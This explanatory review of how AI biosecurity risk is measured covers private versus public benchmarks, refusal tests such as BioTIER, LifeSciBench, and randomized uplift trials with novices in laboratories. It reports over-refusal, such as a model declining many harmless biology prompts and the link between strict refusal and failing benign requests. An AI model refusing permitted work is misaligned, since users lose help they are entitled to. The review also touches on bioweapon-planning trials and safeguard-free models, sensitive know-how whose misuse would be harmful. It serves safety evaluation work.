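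The disadvantage of a private test is that outsiders can't judge its quality. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. After reading the questions, they thought this was probably because a model could choose a biased answer simply by reasoning badly. With a private test, outsiders could compare the rankings but couldn't look for the cause or check the answer key. They know about the disputed answers in VCT only because SecureBio chose to mention them.

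Ho and Berg are also concerned that a developer testing its own model has a reason to look less hard for danger, since finding it can bring delays and restrictions. They suggest placing more trust in outside testers such as government institutes, RAND and SecureBio. But readers would still have to trust those testers about the quality of any private questions.

The owner of a private test could make the test easier to check without revealing much. For example, it could publish which models got each question right while keeping the questions secret. Outsiders could then calculate margins of error and look for questions that weak models get right but strong models get wrong, which can indicate an error in the answer key. A few vetted scientists could read the questions and report on their quality. Public tests would still be useful, because a model that did far better on them than on similar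 private tests would probably have seen some of the public questions in training.

### What a model can do and what it will do

When a model refuses questions, its score on a capability test reflects both what it can do and what it will do for a user. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's molecular biology test and over 90% of the pathogens test. On the questions it answered, it outscored GPT-5.5 on both tests. But its pathogens score is based on less than a tenth of the test, and the model may have refused the harder questions more often.

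The effect can be just as large on ordinary science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on the GPQA Diamond questions. When an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18%, the second-highest on the list. Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell to 94th place when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

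SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, which came out in July 2026, measures willingness directly. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted its 542 prompts into three risk tiers:

- Catastrophe avoidance has 249 prompts about the narrowest, most dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- Biomedical dual-use research has 149 prompts about work with notable potential for misuse, which models should discuss only with verified researchers.
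- Related biology has 144 prompts that models should always answer, including harmless questions about topics that sound dangerous.

A model gets one score for refusing the hazardous prompts in the first two tiers and another for answering the harmless prompts in the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, the most of any model in the study, but it also answered the fewest harmless ones, 76.3%. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the hazardous prompts.

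BioTIER uses three other models to judge whether a response contains what the user requested, but not whether it is correct, so a model that confidently gives useless advice counts as having complied. The refusal score therefore indicates how much information users might get from a model, while a test like VCT indicates how good that information is likely to be.

The wording of a refusal can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5 declined SecureBio's software-based tasks, it sometimes still gave part of the answer. BioTIER's method handles this well because the judges look for the requested information and ignore any disclaimer.

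*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 192 models and eight general safety tests. The models that refused most on two leading tests of harmful requests also tended to do worst at answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of about −0.7. A model's truthfulness had almost no connection with how strictly it refused.

The trade-off can change, though. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Over roughly the same period, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio attributes both changes to filters outside the models. A refusal score for a hosted model can therefore be out of date within a week, whereas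 a capability score stays roughly valid for as long as the model exists.

### LifeSciBench and the work that models still get wrong

On most of these tests, the best models no longer clearly fail, but they do on some newer tests of research usefulness. In June 2026, Liu, Ho and colleagues published *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 tasks. OpenAI built it with the company Tacit Labs and 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks range from interpreting messy data to planning experiments, and just over half come with files such as images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences.

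A grader compares each written answer with a list of points that the scientists drew up for the task, 25 on average. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the available marks. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for biology, had the highest pass rate of the five models tested, at 36.1%. The pass rate was 25.7% for GPT-5.5 and 23.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were 171 tasks that no model ever passed.

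This leaves far more room for improvement than LAB-Bench does, but the real amount is less certain because OpenAI reports no human scores and some good answers may miss the points the graders wanted. Outsiders may have trouble checking this, since OpenAI restricted some of the material for biosafety reasons.

On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but earned at least half the marks on average. It typically failed because it missed a constraint, left a calculation incomplete or used the wrong evidence. Its pass rate was 45.1% on text-only tasks and 28.1% on those with files or web links. It was better than GPT-5.5 at explaining mechanisms and designing experiments, but barely better at producing exact outputs such as DNA sequences.

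## What trials with people show about real uplift

LifeSciBench and the other question sets test what a model produces by itself. An uplift trial compares what people achieve with a model to what similar people achieve without one.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers of these trials recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign some of them to use the model. Both groups then attempt the same task. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent, patience and prior knowledge, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. If people chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might pick the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift.

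Suppose a student's bacteria fail to grow because he left the plate in the fridge overnight. A benchmark question would include that detail, but a student in a trial may not think to mention it to the model. He also has to judge whether the model's reply makes sense and then carry it out by hand. The result of a trial depends on all of these steps.

A trial can also show that a model makes people perform worse. Wrong advice in a laboratory can make someone fail who would have succeeded without the model, whereas a wrong answer on a benchmark earns no mark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it presupposes a positive effect. The guidelines recommend naming the AI system, the outcome, the kind of people and what the comparison group had instead of the model, any of which can change the result.

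### The Active Site trial

Earlier hands-on studies were very small. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help.

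The trial by Hong and colleagues was far larger, with 153 participants. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in summer 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

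The tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They covered pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed cell culture, cloning and virus production within the eight weeks. Participants received goals but no protocols, chose their own materials from a stock list, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

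The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial was close to a direct test of whether models that score well on those benchmarks give people practical help.

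| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |

The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. P is the probability that the group with models would lead by at least this much if the models made no difference.

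The interval for the core workflow is very wide. It is consistent with a true success rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%, taking the internet group's 6.6% as given. Two more completions in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The cell culture result is more favorable to the models. Participants who had them also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but each group had 64 such people, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain it. Luck might explain it, because with four tasks tested this way, the chance that at least one would reach P = 0.025 by accident is about 10%.

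Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. The 22 results aren't independent, because anyone who stops early in a task also misses every later step. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant, which seems fair.

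In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group to complete the workflow. They were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but the trial did not show that they were wrong about the relative effect of models, since 27% divided by 12% is 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote in a commentary for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

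### Wrong advice before anyone reached the bench

Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation for the gap between the models' benchmark scores and the trial's result. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch people at work, as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

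At first the cloning task seemed to support this explanation. Of the 60 people in the group with models who requested materials, Active Site recorded 56 as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 produced the correct plasmids. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, then read the laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them, and had used the wrong ones in the experiment. By each person's last attempt, the 77 people in the group with models divided as follows:

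| How far they got in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not produce the correct plasmids | 17 |
| Produced the correct plasmids | 12 |

So 31 people were working from a plan that could not succeed. Choosing the pieces and the method is purely computational, and the transcripts showed that models had often given wrong advice about it. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed and 12 succeeded, a success rate of 41%. In the earlier count, the figure was 12 out of 56, or 21%.

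The 41% can't simply be applied to everyone else. People who found a workable plan may have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have done worse even with the right plan. But some of the 29 may have found their plan late and run out of time. Still, tacit knowledge alone can't explain the result, because many participants went wrong at a step that required no manual skill.

This raises doubts about relying on Cloning Scenarios, because Claude Opus 4 had scored at or above human level on it in May 2025 and participants had access to that model throughout. The questions probably explain part of the difference. Cloning Scenarios supplies the relevant facts in a specialist's words and offers a list of answers, whereas a beginner may leave out a sequence or not know which details matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written requests much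 worse than 2026 models do. A benchmark made up only of well-written questions would not measure that improvement.

They also found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of the 12 who did. This estimate is optimistic and covers only one of the three core tasks, but it suggests that a null result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to how much models can help beginners now. Measuring that would require testing the newer models with new participants, since good advice helps only people who follow it correctly.

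### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues split their eight task sets between two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet, which largely cancels out differences in ability. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, and most did a single task, either with models or with only the internet. Participants with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, as did participants without models.

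Overall accuracy was about 5% for people without models and just over 17% for people with them. That makes people with models about 3.4 times as accurate, which is a large gain. The headline figure of 4.16 is evidently an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without models.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
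|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the novices had no training in the subject, and on the virology test they scored far below the specialists without a model and slightly above them with one.

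Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from models helping people find the right source. The team also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, so its scores deserve less weight than those from the other sets.

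On LAB-Bench, novices with models scored 18 points lower than models working alone, so they would have done better by copying the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, although 83% of participants tried to check what the models told them. People did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. That exception is less convincing because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

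Deferring to the model is good advice only when the model is usually right. In the Active Site trial, deferring would have led many people to the wrong pieces of DNA. Novices are also poor judges of when to trust an answer. Novices who used models and said they were completely sure were right only about 45% of the time.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 falls between a quiz and laboratory work. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists in biological defence graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme. Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that would have caused the plan to fail.

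The count of critical errors is more informative than the score, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless if it contains one fatal mistake. Removing fatal mistakes brings someone closer to success, at least on paper, but raising the score doesn't necessarily do so.

Anthropic compared the result with limits set as multiples of the internet-only group's score, which Ho and Berg found hard to make sense of. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the fivefold improvement that would have indicated significant additional risk required a score of 125%. Unless the scale went above 100%, no model could have reached that limit. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, the range of possible scores or the reasoning behind the multiples.

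Multiples also depend heavily on how the comparison group performs. A score of 50% by people with a model is twice the score of a group that got 25% and five times that of a group that got 10%. With only eight to ten people in a group, two or three weak planners could shift the multiple considerably. Anthropic said it wasn't sure how uplift in such a test translates into the real world and that it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

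Anthropic had reason to withhold some of the marking scheme, since a list of what makes such a plan work would be hazardous. But it could have published the range of scores at no obvious risk, and outsiders would then have known whether the threshold was reachable.

### Whether benchmark scores predict uplift

For desk work, benchmark scores and uplift have risen together. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two earlier studies that found little uplift. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, the model produced at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy on questions about creating biological threats. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without language models. Anthropic's 2025 result differed, which Anthropic attributes to better models. The studies used different people, tasks and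 grading, so better models may not explain the whole change, but its direction is consistent with the benchmarks.

The size of the gain is much harder to predict. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices matched the average model's score on the pathogens test but scored only about half as high as the models on the molecular biology test, which has the same format. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the models' scores alone.

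That study's design also made it easier for benchmark scores to predict uplift, because the tasks were themselves benchmark questions. Someone who passes a question to a model that can answer it should do better on that question. Participants did not have to work out which question to ask, and each task ended when they submitted an answer.

The Active Site trial removed both of those advantages. Many of the same models were available, and the models had similar scores and were released within a few months of each other. Yet the measured effect on the full workflow was close to zero, with wide uncertainty. So a benchmark score can't determine uplift by itself, even for people with similar training. High scores on ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios were a reasonable sign that models would help with individual steps, but they didn't show that beginners would finish the work.

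More experienced users might close some of this gap. The review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the cell culture task, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner, so the comparison covered a narrow range of experience. Righetti considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

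### Skill, equipment, materials and repeated testing

Sceptics argue that even a perfect adviser would not remove the main obstacles. One of these is a lack of hands-on skill, which researchers call somatic tacit knowledge. People acquire this skill through physical practice, and neither a quiz nor a written plan tests it.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting within days under supervision, or weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no handbook covers takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that some harmful outcomes may not require it. They cite the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological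 systems, as evidence that basic skills are common.

iGEM students work in teams and usually have teachers, so Active Site's internet group is a better test of what people can learn alone. Without a model or a teacher, 55% of that group succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But fewer than 7% completed the core workflow. Individual skills seem easier to acquire than sceptics suppose, but combining them is difficult.

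Equipment is another obstacle. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Many people already have access to a laboratory through work or study, but most of them also have some training, so trials with novices are less informative about them. It is also possible that a well-equipped laboratory isn't necessary, but outsiders can't easily check this without the kind of detail that nobody should publish.

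There is a similar dispute about whether obtaining materials is a barrier. Active Site tested whether participants could choose the right materials, but not whether they could obtain them. Anthropic argues that cheaper and more standardised supplies have made obtaining them less of a barrier than it used to be. Its planning trial covered acquisition only on paper, so it did not test whether participants could get the materials either.

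The last objection is that biological work needs repeated testing. Norwood, whom Ho and Berg quote, accepts that AI could help at the design stage but says the move to the physical world remains "a significant pinch point". A model can help interpret each failed attempt, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's harmless cloning project, and so reduce the number of attempts needed. Each attempt still takes time, supplies and space, and carries the risk that someone notices.

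Both sides can accept the same measured uplift and still disagree about the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice has a 2% chance of obtaining a laboratory and materials, and a 5% chance of succeeding once they have them, for an overall chance of 0.1%. If a model raises that 5% to 10%, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%. A sceptic will stress that this is still tiny, while someone who worries about catastrophe will stress that it has doubled and that many people might try. A trial like Active Site's can inform only the estimate of success in the laboratory.

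The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports an attempt to connect such results to actual risk. Forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller multiple makes sense if other obstacles remain and some outbreaks have nothing to do with novices using AI. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it quantifies how much the forecasters think a laboratory result should count.

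### Why trials can err in either direction

Participants in Active Site's trial had several advantages over a real attacker. They had a stocked laboratory, could do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and faced a simplified version of cloning. The models they used had no safety filters. Some of these advantages helped both groups equally, so they could raise both success rates without changing the ratio between them. A trial overestimates uplift when it removes obstacles that a model couldn't have helped with, because advice makes the most difference in the steps that remain.

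Other features of the trial probably made the models look less useful. Participants had only eight weeks, weren't allowed to study at home, and couldn't ask anyone for help. Many also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded a photograph, although one might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. It is unclear whether using the models better would have helped much, because people who used them more heavily did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

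A trial's results also depend on which outcome it measures. Requiring participants to complete the whole workflow is realistic, since an attacker would have to finish it too, but it can hide real progress when very few people finish. Counting intermediate steps is more sensitive, but it gives credit for progress that might never lead to success. Righetti expects the low completion rates to help in planning future trials, because researchers now know roughly what novices can do without a model. They can run longer trials or recruit more people to avoid getting only nine completions again.

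Trials also go out of date. This one took a team of four more than a year to set up, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are still cheaper to repeat, but that advantage shrinks if they become too easy for new models within months.

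Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. If a trial showed a dangerous level of uplift, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. This works only for hosted models, and only if the risk in the months before the trial is tolerable.
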